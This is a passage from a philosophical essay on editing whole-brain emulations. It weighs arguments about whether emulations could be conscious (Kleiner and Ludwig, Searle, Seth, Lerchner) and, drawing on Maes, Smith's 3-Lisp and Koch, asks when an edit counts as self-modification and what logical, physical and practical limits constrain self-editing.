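They explain the idea with a theory that predicts a car's path from its steering, brakes and accelerator. Adding a heavy box to the boot changes the path, so load is dynamically relevant to that theory. The colour of the seats isn't, because the car would take the same path whatever the colour. For consciousness, let k_T be the course that a system S takes according to an ordinary scientific theory T, and k_M its course according to a theory of consciousness M. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if:

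S is conscious in k_M  ⇒  k_M|T ≠ k_T

The symbol |T means "described in the terms of theory T". So if S is conscious, it must change over time in a way that differs from what T predicts.

Chip manufacturers try to rule out such differences. They check a chip's design before production and test the finished product, to make sure that it computes exactly what its specification requires. They prevent or correct deviations, such as those caused by electrons leaking through a transistor's insulation. If k* is what the chip really does, this testing enforces:

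k*|comp = k_comp

Here "comp" is the theory of computation that the chip must follow. If consciousness would make a chip depart from its specification, and the chip never does, the chip isn't conscious.

Consciousness might affect only the electrons, and too slightly to alter the computation. The proof covers this case by assuming that an AI system's consciousness would depend on what it computes. A run with slight deviations in the electrons' behavior carries out the same computation as a run without them, so if one is conscious, the other is too. But if consciousness always causes deviations, the run without them can't be conscious, so neither run is.

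Editing the data couldn't give consciousness a way to affect the chip. An edit gives the chip a different computation, which it carries out just as strictly. Suppose neuroscientists discovered exactly how consciousness alters the way neurons fire, and an editor added that effect to the simulator as an extra rule. The emulation would behave more like a conscious brain, but the chip would still be doing only what its specification required. Random numbers wouldn't help much either. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that consciousness could have its systematic effects merely by choosing among outcomes whose probabilities the specification has already fixed. For the same reason, they doubt that small manufacturing faults would leave enough room for those effects.

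If they are right, editors also lose the most obvious way to check their work, which is to ask the emulated person. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that consciousness can't be the reason an AI system says it is conscious. An emulated person's report that an edit had cured a headache would therefore be no evidence that there had been a headache.

Kleiner and Ludwig find dynamical relevance plausible, though they don't claim to have established it. Their reason is that experiments on consciousness seem to depend on it. If a volunteer presses a button on seeing an image, for example, the experiment works only if consciously seeing the image affects the button press.

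But consciousness could make that difference without any departure from ordinary science. If seeing an image is a certain process in the brain, it causes the button press, and a neuroscientist who describes only neurons will still predict the press correctly. The definition of dynamical relevance requires more than this, as the proof shows in a step where relevance "passes downward". If consciousness changes what happens at the level of neurons, it must also change what happens at the most basic level, which Kleiner and Ludwig suggest thinking of as quantum theory. So the theorem applies only if conscious brains do something that quantum theory, without consciousness, would not predict. People who think brains obey ordinary physics have good reason to reject that assumption, and they can do so while still agreeing that pain makes people shout.

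### Whether consciousness needs living matter

Some critics hold that only living things can be conscious, and some hold that a physical system computes only if someone describes it as computing. These claims often appear together, but neither follows from the other.

| View | Does consciousness need living matter? | Does computation exist only under a description? |
|---|---|---|
| Seth's biological naturalism | Yes | The view doesn't depend on it |
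| Searle | Not necessarily, but it needs causal powers equal to a brain's | Yes |
| Lerchner | No | Yes |
| IIT | No | The theory doesn't depend on it |

In Searle's best-known argument, a man in a room follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He still thought that machines could think, since brains are machines. But he thought they would need "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", and he didn't say exactly which powers those are.

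If an editor rewrote the rulebook so that cheerful answers became miserable ones, the man would copy out different symbols and feel no sadder. Functionalists reply that the misery, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of rules, records and man. They never claimed that the man himself would feel it, any more than the last of Chalmers's tiny people would. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But this doesn't clearly show that there is no understanding, only that the man doesn't notice any, because he might not have access to the thoughts of a system running in his head.

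Seth gives a more specific reason to think that life matters. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he links emotion, mood and the basic feeling of being alive to the brain's predictions about the body's state. The brain makes these predictions to keep the body alive. Living things also continually rebuild themselves, and Seth suspects that the predictions can't be separated from that process.

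Suppose an emulation includes a simulated body, and an editor raises its stored blood-sugar level. The emulated person stops asking for food. In a living body, the added sugar would have fed cells that needed it. The computer has no such cells, and the edit doesn't change its electricity supply. On Seth's view, the editor has changed a model of a need, and no feeling of hunger depended on it, because changing a real feeling would require changing something alive.

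*Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but replies that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Kanai and Ma similarly think that any such critic must identify the missing structure and explain why consciousness requires it. Seth, unlike Searle, has identified one, but he hasn't fully explained why consciousness requires it. If a mood is a prediction about the body, an emulation could make the same prediction about its simulated body, so Seth needs a further reason why only the biological one would feel like anything. Nobody has ruled out such a reason, so the biological view remains possible, but it doesn't yet explain why edits to an emulation would fail.

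### Whether computation exists only under a description

Lerchner's argument doesn't mention metabolism. He works at Google DeepMind but says the paper doesn't represent his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

Lerchner argues that physical processes are continuous, and that symbols appear only when someone who already has experiences divides those processes into a limited set of meaningful states, as engineers do when they decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a conscious "mapmaker" and can't produce one. The "abstraction fallacy" is Lerchner's term for mistaking the mapmaker's description for the physical process itself.

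On this view, an editor who doubles the strength of a simulated synapse changes only some electrical charges in a computer. Those charges represent a synapse, and the change represents a doubling of its strength, only to people who know how the data encodes it. Editing the data would therefore change no mind, just as correcting a map doesn't move the mountains it shows.

Lerchner extends the argument to emulations with robot bodies. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and the program handles only the numbers. Motors then turn the program's results into movement. According to Lerchner, the sensors and motors don't make the computation any less abstract. But a human brain doesn't handle light either. The eye converts light into electrical signals, and the brain works with those. If Lerchner answers that nerve signals are real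 physical events, functionalists can say the same of the charges in the computer.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto trace much of this argument to earlier work. Alfred Korzybski warned in 1933 that "the map is not the territory". Searle made a similar point about computers in 1980, and later writers argued that what a machine computes depends on how people describe or use it. Bishop and Nasuto think that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness.

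Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, compares a computer to a book. A reader needs to know the language, and the book doesn't contain that knowledge. Likewise, nothing inside a computer specifies how to turn its voltages into facts about the world. Since conscious experience contains meaningful information about the world, Worden concludes that computers can't be conscious. The same reasoning applies to neurons, because nothing in their spikes specifies what they mean. Worden accepts this and concludes that something besides computation must be happening in the brain. Anyone who doubts that will probably take the brain as evidence that signals can have meaning without an outside reader, perhaps because of how the signals guide the body's behaviour.

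The most direct reply to Lerchner is the same as for the relabelled half-adder. A gate responds the same way to every voltage in the range for 0, whatever anyone calls it. Living neurons, which no engineer designed, similarly either fire or stay silent. So physical processes can sort continuous quantities into a few kinds of event without a conscious mapmaker.

Philosophers known as mechanistic computationalists therefore treat computation as a property of organised physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto object that someone still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends, and how the description corresponds to the mechanism. They are partly right. The gate's behaviour limits which descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't determine a single level of detail, and the circuitry doesn't determine whether the emulation includes the simulator, the simulated body or the power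 supply. IIT's rule is to use the boundary and level of detail with the highest φs, but applying that rule to an ordinary computer splits it into fragments.

Biologists make similar choices about whether to count the spinal cord as part of the brain, or whether to describe a neuron by its spikes or by its chemistry. People are conscious whichever description biologists choose. So the fact that a description is partly arbitrary doesn't show that the thing described has no mind.

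## When an edit counts as self-modification

In *Computational reflection*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes gives the example of a program that steers a robot arm and keeps a record of the arm's position. Pushing the arm changes the record, and changing the record moves the arm. Maes calls the arm and the record "causally connected" because a change in either produces a matching change in the other.

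Some programs keep records of themselves. If such a record is causally connected to the program, then according to Maes it is always accurate, and the program can change itself by changing the record. This doesn't require a mind, so an emulation could modify itself even if its critics are right that it feels nothing.

An emulation's data represent both the biological brain that engineers scanned and the emulated brain that is now running. Editing the data does nothing to the biological brain. But the data are connected to the emulated brain even more closely than the robot's record is to its arm. The robot's record could be wrong if the arm jammed, whereas the number in memory can't be wrong about a simulated neuron's voltage, because the neuron has no voltage apart from that number.

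### Live and inert representations

A representation is live if changing it changes the running system, and inert if changing it has no effect until someone loads it. The table applies Maes's two-way test to four things an engineer might call "the emulation's data".

| Item | Does it change when the running emulation changes? | Does the running emulation change when someone alters it? |
|---|---|---|
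| Working data in memory | Yes | Yes |
| Log of past voltages | Yes, it gains entries | No |
| Last night's backup | No | Not until someone loads it |
| Printed wiring diagram | No | No |

Raising a neuron's voltage in the working data can make the neuron fire, while the same change to a log only makes the log inaccurate.

Whether a file is live depends on how the simulator uses it. A simulator might copy all the connection strengths into faster memory when it starts and never read the original file again. Changing that file would then have no effect until the next restart, even though people describe the emulation as "running from" it.

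### A program that can reach its own interpreter

In the summer of 1976, Brian Cantwell Smith, an MIT student, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto on KRL, a language for representing knowledge. To learn it, he tried to describe KRL in KRL. He abandoned the exercise but began to wonder whether someone could build a system that ran by following a description of itself. His first working answer was the programming language 3-Lisp, which he presented in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982). He used the phrase "causally connected" there before Maes did.

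An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, much as a simulator works through an emulation's data. A Lisp interpreter keeps track of the "environment", which lists the variables and their values, and the "continuation", which specifies what the interpreter will do after the current step. Programs in most languages have little or no access to either.

A 3-Lisp program can define "reflective" procedures. When the interpreter reaches one, it passes the procedure the current environment and continuation as ordinary data. The procedure runs at the interpreter's own level, where it can inspect and change both. The interpreter then resumes from the changed versions.

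In an example from Maes, a program has to divide x by y, where x is 36 and y has no value. Normally the program would stop with an error. A reflective procedure looks for y in the environment, finds nothing, adds an entry that sets y to 1, and lets the division continue, so the answer is 36. If y is already 12, the procedure leaves it unchanged and the answer is 3.

Adding the entry for y is a state edit. Programs can also make rule edits by adding new kinds of instruction to the language. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) gives a drastic example, in which a user defines an instruction called QUIT. The interpreter stops because QUIT ignores the continuation, which holds everything the interpreter was going to do next, and returns the word DONE.

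Another interpreter then takes over, because the 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program and needs a copy of itself to run it, which needs another copy, and so on for ever. Smith showed that a real computer can still run the language. As des Rivières explains, nearly all the copies would do the same routine work, so the computer has to create only the few that a program interferes with.

Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988) distinguishes two steps in this process. "Reification" turns part of the running program into data, and "reflection" installs data as part of the running program. Smith's *Computational Reflections* (2026) describes the second step as going from a description of a possible state to being in that state. Loading an edited backup into a simulator does much the same for an emulation.

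An emulated person who could edit their own data would have only some of the powers of a 3-Lisp program. The data describe neurons, whereas a 3-Lisp program can also access a description of its interpreter. To change the simulator, the person would also need access to its code.

A system's ability to examine and modify itself is no sign of a mind. Smith recalls someone suggesting at a meeting in the late 1970s that self-awareness in a computer would be nearly enough for consciousness. He objected that he could easily build a self-aware computer if someone first told him how to build one that was aware of a tree. He had already made systems that examined and modified themselves, and he would have argued in court that they weren't conscious of anything.

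### Koch's test for self-modification

Florentin Koch (not Christof Koch, who supports IIT) gives a more general account in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026). For Koch, a system modifies itself when its own functioning, "rather than solely" an outside intervention, changes its organisation.

A passing change of state isn't enough, because the system may still be working in exactly the same way. Fiske (2026), in *Dynamic Level Sets*, similarly requires a self-modifiable system to be able to add, replace or delete its own rules. In the simplest description of a brain, the state x changes while the rule f stays the same. Koch adds the rules to the things that can change:

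(x, R, M, N) at time t+1 = F(x, R, M, N, W) at time t

R stands for the system's rules, M for the mechanisms that change them, N for the criteria the system uses to judge changes, and W for its surroundings.

Koch insists on stating the boundary of the system first. Engineers train a language model with a separate program, the optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers. If the system is the model alone, something outside it has modified it, but if the system includes the optimiser, it may count as modifying itself. Both descriptions are accurate, but of different systems, and drawing the larger boundary doesn't give the model any new power over itself.

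Koch then sorts changes by the deepest thing they reach.

| What changes | Koch's human example | Possible case in an emulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the organisation | Pulling a hand away from something painful | Voltages rise and fall as the person hears a tune |
| A local rule | The strength of a learned association | One synapse becomes stronger |
| A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | Sorting cards by a new principle after the old one stops working | All learning becomes twice as fast |
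| A criterion for judging changes | A life-changing experience that alters someone's preferences | The person no longer counts patience as a reason to keep an edit |

The last kind of change raises the problem of which criterion to use in judging the new criterion. Koch knows of no uncontroversial example of such a change in a present-day machine.

To see the difference between the second and third rows, consider the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, which Koch uses as an example. After each lesson, the strength V of an association changes by:

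ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

λ is the greatest strength the association can reach, and αβ sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2, each lesson closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so V goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. An editor could skip the lessons by writing 0.488 straight into memory, which changes a local rule. The person would still learn the next association at the usual speed, reaching 0.2 after one lesson. If the editor doubled αβ to 0.4 instead, every new association would go to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784.

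A single test of behaviour might not distinguish these edits, so Koch proposes giving the system several new tasks. A local change should affect what the system has learned but leave how it learns much the same, while a change to the mechanism should show up in all the new tasks.

### Knowing about a part and being able to change it

Koch also distinguishes what a system can represent about itself from what it can change. Someone with a complete map of their own brain still couldn't alter a particular synapse, while synapses change whenever people learn, although hardly anyone could describe one. Koch calls a change "blind" if the system's representation of itself plays no part in producing it, and "reflexive" if it does. A person who notices that a strategy keeps failing and decides to try another has made a reflexive change. Any of the changes in the table can be blind or reflexive.

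People's descriptions of themselves, unlike Maes's causally connected records, are often mistaken. Koch cites an experiment in which participants explained their reasons for choices they hadn't made. An emulated person would presumably be just as fallible, and could be wrong about why they did something even if their data recorded every simulated synapse correctly.

### Four ways to lose a fear of dogs

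Suppose an emulated woman, Ana, is afraid of dogs, and weakening certain synapses would remove the fear. For now, let the system be Ana's working data and the simulator that runs it. The synapses could become weaker in four ways.

If an operator edits Ana without asking, the edit is not self-modification, because Ana has done nothing. Treating the whole company as a single system that modifies itself would give Ana no more say in the matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) mentions the worry that an emulated person's mind would run on an operating system controlled by someone who might not have that person's interests at heart. The paper adds that people may worry more if they believe the emulation would really be them.

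**Ana asks for the edit.** Her thoughts about her fear now help cause the change, but the operator still carries it out. How much of the change is Ana's depends on how specific her request is. If she asks to be less afraid, the operator has to choose which synapses to edit, but if she lists the synapses and their new strengths, the operator has little to do beyond entering them. The operator can refuse either request. It seems most accurate to say that Ana directs a modification that the operator performs.

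Ana makes the edit herself, using write access to her own data. Her simulated motor neurons fire, her simulated fingers press keys, and an editing tool turns the keystrokes into new numbers in memory. The simulator reads those numbers at its next step. An output of the emulation has changed the rule the emulation runs on, which is self-modification if the boundary includes the tool.

The main reason to include the tool but not the operator is that the tool carries out whatever Ana commands, while the operator makes decisions. But an operator who obeyed every instruction would be doing the job of a tool, and a tool can have restrictions built in. Maes describes a database that, when anyone tries to change an employee's salary, checks whether the person has permission and whether the new figure is reasonable. If the company controls similar checks on Ana's data, it keeps part of the control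 over her.

The edit is reflexive because Ana's knowledge of the stored strengths guides what she types. But she might know that a certain number is 0.8 without knowing that it has anything to do with dogs, in which case she would be representing the synapse but not its role in her fear, and her choice would be close to a guess. If she edited last night's backup by mistake, she would stay just as frightened, because the backup isn't running.

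**Ana learns** from a few months among friendly dogs. Her simulated neurons fire, the learning rule calculates new connection strengths, and the simulator writes them into her data. Ana's own operation has produced a lasting change in how she works, without anyone editing her. The dogs' contribution doesn't rule this out as self-modification, because Koch excludes only changes that come solely from outside. The fly model discussed earlier couldn't change this way because it has no learning rule. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), by contrast, assumes that an uploaded mind will go on changing and "be shaped by its own experiences".

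### Surgery, drugs and practice

| How Ana changes | What carries out the change | Self-modification? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator edits her unasked | The operator | No | Surgery on an unconscious patient who never agreed to it |
| She asks for an edit | The operator | Only in part | Surgery the patient has chosen |
| She edits her own data | Her commands and the editing tool | Yes, if the tool is inside the boundary | No close equivalent |
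| She learns | The learning rule, run by the simulator | Yes | Practice |

Taking a drug falls somewhere between chosen surgery and editing one's own data. The patient takes the pill without a surgeon, but other people worked out what it should do. It also acts wherever its target molecules are, so the patient can't restrict it to the synapses behind one fear. Ana would be doing something similar if she installed an edit that a company had written for all its customers. A drug that wears off by the evening is mostly a state edit, so taking one is not self-modification in the sense of a lasting change.

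Practice combines reflexive and blind change. A pianist decides to work on the left hand because they correctly believe it is weak, so self-knowledge guides the practice. But the pianist could not name or choose the synapses that change as a result. If Ana seeks out dogs because she wants to lose her fear, her learning is reflexive and blind in the same way.

### What is new about editing an emulation

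In an emulation that learns, ordinary experience rewrites the representation. When an emulated person practises the piano, for example, her stored data changes. If she changes herself by practising, then rewriting stored data can be self-modification.

Write access adds the ability to change single parts deliberately. To strengthen a particular synapse by experience, Ana would have to do something that made the two neurons it connects fire in the right order, and the same activity would probably strengthen many other synapses too. With write access, she could change that synapse alone. She could also set it to a strength that no amount of practice would have produced, or alter the learning rule if it is part of the data she can edit.

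Koch suggests that people tend to describe their goals and strategies much better than the machinery underneath, while the machinery of current AI systems is often easy for their designers to inspect but not for the systems themselves. Ana would be an unusual combination of the two. She could talk about her fear as well as any biological person and call up any one of her synapses on a screen, but she might have no idea which synapses produced the fear.

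Maes's distinction between two kinds of self-representation explains why this gap matters. In 3-Lisp, the description of the interpreter is also what runs the program, so changing it automatically changes how the program runs. Other designs would let a program contain a general statement about itself, such as that its reasoning must finish within a certain time, and the interpreter would have to make the statement true. Maes thought it an open question how far anyone could build such designs. Ana's synapses resemble the 3-Lisp description because the simulator uses them directly. "Be less afraid of dogs" is a statement of the other kind, and something would have to translate it into changes to her synapses before it could have an effect.

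Write access would also make Ana harder for other people to understand. Maes warns that when a system can modify itself, people can no longer rely on its original program to find out what it does. The company's records of Ana could be out of date an hour after she started editing.

### Does only a change to the hardware count?

Storing a new number changes a machine physically. Some people may feel that Ana's edit isn't genuine self-modification because it changes only what the machine stores, but they would have to argue that only changes to wiring or materials count.

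In that form, it doesn't rule out brains modifying themselves. Learning changes the physical structure of synapses, so someone could consistently hold that people modify themselves by practising but Ana doesn't.

This view has no obvious place for some of the changes brains make. In the card-sorting test Koch describes, people work out a sorting rule from feedback on whether they are right, then find a new one when the rule changes. Koch also describes evidence that the front of the brain keeps current goals active and so influences processing elsewhere. If ongoing activity maintains the new sorting rule, a person can start working in a different way before any wiring has changed. The objector can fairly answer that, in a card game, a switch of a few minutes isn't a lasting change. That answer would be less convincing if the same kind of activity held a rule in place for years.

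The objection is harder to defend if Ana runs on two machines, one an ordinary computer and the other a neuromorphic chip with a physical connection for each synapse. She types the same command on both, and on both she stops avoiding dogs. According to the objection, she has modified herself only on the second machine.

That conclusion is reasonable if the system is the machine, since only the second machine's working connections have changed. If the system is a set of simulated neurons and their effects on one another, the same change has happened on both machines. Supporters of IIT have a reason to choose the machine. Their more serious objection, though, is that nobody is there to do the modifying, because they think an ordinary computer contains no single subject corresponding to Ana. The hardware objection is strongest when it rests on a theory like IIT about where minds are. Without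 such a theory, it is hard to see why Ana's success should depend on the chip.

### Does the simulator make every change?

When a simulated synapse changes strength, the simulator reads the old number, calculates a new one and stores it. So perhaps the mind modifies nothing, even when Ana is learning, because the simulator makes every change to the data.

This would be right if the boundary enclosed only the data. But data that no simulator is running don't think, learn or fear dogs. If there is a mind here at all, it has to include the process that makes the numbers affect one another, so a boundary that leaves out the simulator excludes the mind as well as its ability to modify itself.

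The objection would also apply to brains. When a biological synapse becomes stronger, molecules in the two cells make the change, not the strength itself. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) observes that in most cases of self-modification, one part of a system changes another while some of the structure stays the same. Its example is the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself by following a description that it doesn't rewrite during construction. A system can modify itself even if the part that changes doesn't make the change, just as people can cut their own hair with their hands.

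The molecules belong to a particular brain, whereas a simulator is a general-purpose program that might be running a thousand other people. But this difference doesn't explain why every change should be attributed to the simulator. Des Rivières describes a program in BASIC, run by an interpreter, which may in turn be run by microcode inside the processor. If whatever runs a program does everything that the program appears to do, then the interpreter does nothing either, because the microcode runs it. By the same reasoning, the changes would have to be attributed to the circuits underneath Ana's simulator rather than to the simulator itself.

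Smith also questions treating the simulator as active and the data as passive. If a computer's memory is divided into two parts, one for a program and one for its data, changing either part can change what the computer does. People describe a change to the first part as running a different program and a change to the second as running the same program on different data, but Smith argues that nothing in the patterns of bits requires that description.

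If the simulator counts as part of Ana, the company would modify her from outside by replacing it with a version that used a different learning rule, even if every number in her data stayed the same.

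## What editing the data cannot reach

Suppose the company lets Ana rewrite her simulator's code as well as her data. She could then give every synapse a new learning rule or invent a type of neuron that no brain contains. She would still face three kinds of limits. Logical limits would hold on any machine, physical limits depend on what the machine is made of, and practical limits could be removed with enough time, money or knowledge.

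### Something has to do the running

Maes remarks that a system can modify itself only so far and still run. She concludes that some kernel of the system must stay inaccessible to its own edits, and compares this to the difficulty of starting a computer, where the program that loads other programs must itself be loaded. If Ana stopped halfway through overwriting the code that carries out her edits, she would have no working code left to finish the overwrite.

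Douglas Hofstadter makes a similar point about people in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in passages collected in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*. People can change their mental rules, and even their rules for changing rules, but they can't make their neurons work in a non-neural way by thinking. Hofstadter calls the neurons the "inviolate substrate" of thought. The lowest-level rules need no further rule to permit them, because they are built into the hardware and run automatically.

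Neurons are less fixed than this suggests, since learning changes their connections. Bennett argues in *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025) that living things are more adaptable than computers because they adapt at deeper levels, down to single cells. But thinking does not change the laws of chemistry and physics that govern neurons.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that a suitably designed program can rewrite every region of itself, including its kernel, which seems to contradict Maes. The program installs a new kernel and passes control to it before the old one is removed. Ana could replace her simulator in the same way, by starting a new one, giving it her current state and then deleting the old one. So no particular piece of code has to stay the same forever. But the proof assumes that a machine runs the program throughout,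 and the program can't rewrite that machine.

The rule f turns the state x(t) into the next state. Storing part of the rule in memory makes it part of x and leaves a simpler, more general f. Engineers can repeat this many times, but they can't move all of f into x, because a state with no rule acting on it never changes. Some rule must therefore remain, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. It might be a simulator, a processor or the laws of physics, and Bennett thinks there is no way to know where the stack of layers ends.

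### Running a simulator on a simulator

An engineer could make Ana's processor editable by writing a second simulator that imitates it and running Ana's simulator on that. The imitated processor is data, so Ana could change how it multiplies, which no edit could do to the real chip. The fixed core would then be the second simulator and the chip beneath it. A third simulator would make the second one editable too, but however many were added, the lowest simulator and the chip would remain fixed.

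*GNU epsilon* (2012), a thesis on an extensible programming language, explains that if one layer of interpretation makes a program k times slower, n layers make it kⁿ times slower. It reports that tenfold slowdowns were common and that the effect was obvious after very few layers. At a tenfold slowdown per layer, three extra layers would make Ana run a thousand times slower, and one day of her life would take about two years and nine months. She might not notice if her simulated surroundings slowed down equally, but she could no longer hold a conversation with anyone outside. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) mentions that a single layer could make a program 100 times slower. With three such layers, her day would take about 2,700 years.

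Specialisation puts a practical limit on editing a representation. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) shows that any finite stack of interpreters is equivalent to a single system with one rule for getting from each overall state to the next. Programmers can also remove a layer by specialisation, which merges an interpreter with the program it runs into one faster program. The merged program no longer uses the description of the removed layer, so if Ana edited that description, her changes would have no effect until someone repeated the merge. She would have to choose between the faster program and one she could modify directly by editing the description.

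### Memory, speed and reliability

Editing the data cannot give a machine more memory, a faster processor or better parts. Maes lists finite memory and finite processor power among the limits on any real system, and recommends that systems represent these limits so they can plan around them.

If Ana's machine has only the 8,000 terabytes estimated earlier for a human brain's connections, she can't double the number of her connections without recording each one less precisely. She can also trade memory for reliability. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, storing three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance to about three in a million. But the memory cells still fail as often as before, and extra copies don't help if the power goes off.

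On an FPGA or a neuromorphic chip, new data can change which circuits the signals pass through, but only by choosing among connections that the manufacturer built.

These limits apply to editing, but Ana could still change her substrate by acting through the outside world. She could email a supplier, pay for more memory and have a technician install it, much as people get glasses or pacemakers. Other people could refuse at several points in this process.

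### Effects that the model leaves out

An editor can't directly adjust a chemical that the modellers left out. Adding a column called "hormone level" to the database would not affect the emulation, because the simulator has no instruction to read it.

An editor can sometimes imitate a missing setting by changing values that the data does contain. The fly model described earlier gives every neuron the same threshold, 7 mV above its resting level, so an editor can't lower the threshold of just one neuron to make it more excitable. If a chemical would lower a neuron's threshold to 5 mV above rest in a real fly, the editor can instead multiply the strength of all that neuron's incoming connections by 1.4, which has exactly the same effect on when it fires in the model. With either change, an isolated signal through 116 synapses is enough to make the resting neuron fire, while the original model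 needs 162.

Editing the data can reproduce a steady chemical effect, but not the effect of a chemical that builds up over an hour of stress and then fades. The model's description of a single neuron has no variable that tracks the past hour. The voltage and the input both fade within a fraction of a second, and the connection strengths don't change by themselves. The editor could adjust the strengths by hand every few minutes, but those changes would come from the editor rather than the simulation. A better solution is to rewrite the simulator to include a variable for the chemical and a rule for how it rises and falls.

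If an editor has access to the simulator and someone knows what the chemical does, the limit is practical. Missing values may be a harder obstacle. If the original scan didn't record how much of the chemical each part of Ana's brain contained, and the scanning destroyed the brain, the editor can fill in averages from other people but may have no way to recover Ana's own values.

### What a system can learn about itself

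Even complete access to the data might not give Ana complete knowledge of herself. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves a theorem about this, meant to cover everything from cells to computers. The theorem assumes that the system is finite and physically separable from its surroundings, meaning that the two are not quantum-entangled. Whatever the system learns about its surroundings must then cross a boundary that carries a limited number of bits.

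To get meaningful information from those bits, a system needs a physical standard of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a ruler. Fields and colleagues call such a standard a "quantum reference frame". Building one generally takes many more bits than it can read, so it can't take in enough information to count its own parts, let alone establish how it would respond to every input. According to the theorem, a system also can't use one of its standards to determine these things about another, and one component can't determine them about a different component. Adding a supervising component wouldn't help, because it would have the same limits.

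For systems without quantum effects, the result follows from Moore's older theorem that no finite series of tests can establish what a sealed box does. A box that has output 0 in a thousand tests may still output 1 in the next. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) had also derived limits from the fact that any device making inferences about the universe is part of it. Those limits hold whatever the laws of physics are.

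Fields and colleagues conclude that a system's models of itself can only be "heuristic", meaning useful but incomplete, and that the system can't fully test them. They apply this to programs that edit themselves, where the module that makes a change can't fully determine, before or afterwards, how the change will affect the edited module's behaviour. They likewise describe the networks that control genes as tinkerers, because these networks alter a cell while registering only a coarse summary of its state.

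They conclude that no component can act on another specifically to replace one of its functions with a chosen new one. Nothing in the proof stops Ana from finding a connection strength of 0.8 and changing it to 0.4, but she can't establish from the inside everything the change will do to her. The same restriction applies to outside observers. Surgeons have never known the complete input-output function of any brain, and many operations succeed anyway. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect surprises from self-modification, but it gives no estimate of how many there will be or how bad.

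The result is also compatible with the work of Zhang and colleagues, whose program has a complete description of itself. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself plus anything else, so they use a familiar programming trick and build the program from two parts, a template with a gap and instructions for filling the gap with the template. Following the instructions produces the whole text, including the instructions. The programmer supplied this description, so the program did not discover it by observing itself, and having the text does not amount to knowing what the program will do in every situation.

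Ana's text is a file that she can consult one entry at a time, but she couldn't memorise it. Her memories are stored in the synapses that the file lists, so learning one entry would make others out of date.

### Predicting what an edit will do

No program that Ana could buy to check her edits can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever delete its own backups. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, deletes its backups if the answer is "no", and never deletes them if the answer is "yes". The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered, so it cannot exist.

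Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that no method can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the result meets a given standard of performance. Any method that always gives an answer will approve some bad rewrites or reject some good ones.

These are logical limits on programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could follow it until a state repeated. But 8,000 terabytes of memory can be in 2 to the power of 64 quadrillion states, and the messages Ana gets from other people would keep changing the path. The limit for an actual emulation is therefore practical, though no conceivable computer could overcome it by trying every case.

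Ordinary software presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), software engineers avoid code that modifies itself because they can't control it, predict its behaviour or analyse it in advance. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) attributes "pernicious bugs" to the features that let modern programs inspect themselves.

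People can still check a particular edit. Turning the half-adder's XOR gate into an OR gate changes one of four sums, and anyone can work out all four. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the text itself. A program can easily confirm that an edit changes only the synapses Ana listed, that every new strength is within a normal range and that every connection leads to a neuron that exists. *Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) describes a comparable check in some programming languages, which examine a program's changes to itself for type errors, such as text where a number should be, before the changed part runs.

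Proofs about behaviour are sometimes possible too. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that switching now has a higher expected value than continuing to search for something better. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the machine doesn't have to decide whether every rewrite is an improvement. It makes no change when it finds no proof, so it may miss many improvements. Its proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and what counts as valuable. Nobody could yet write down such assumptions for Ana's fear of dogs, though it is easy to do so for a half-adder.

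### Edits that make later edits harder to judge

Some edits could damage an emulated mind's ability to notice and correct mistakes, which Koch calls the problem of viability. Changing a local rule may spoil one skill, but changing the mechanism that revises rules affects every later revision.

The learning equation discussed earlier, ΔV = αβ(λ − V), gives a simple example. When λ is 1, the strength of an association should approach 1 as the lessons go on. The table shows what happens if Ana mistypes the learning speed αβ.

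| αβ | After lesson 1 | After lesson 2 | After lesson 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (normal) | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.488 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 4.375 |

With the learning speed set to 2.5, each lesson overshoots by more than the last, and Ana's associations swing wildly. Setting it to 0 could be worse, because the harm would be harder to notice. She would feel much as she did before, but would form no new associations, including any between the edit and the trouble it caused.

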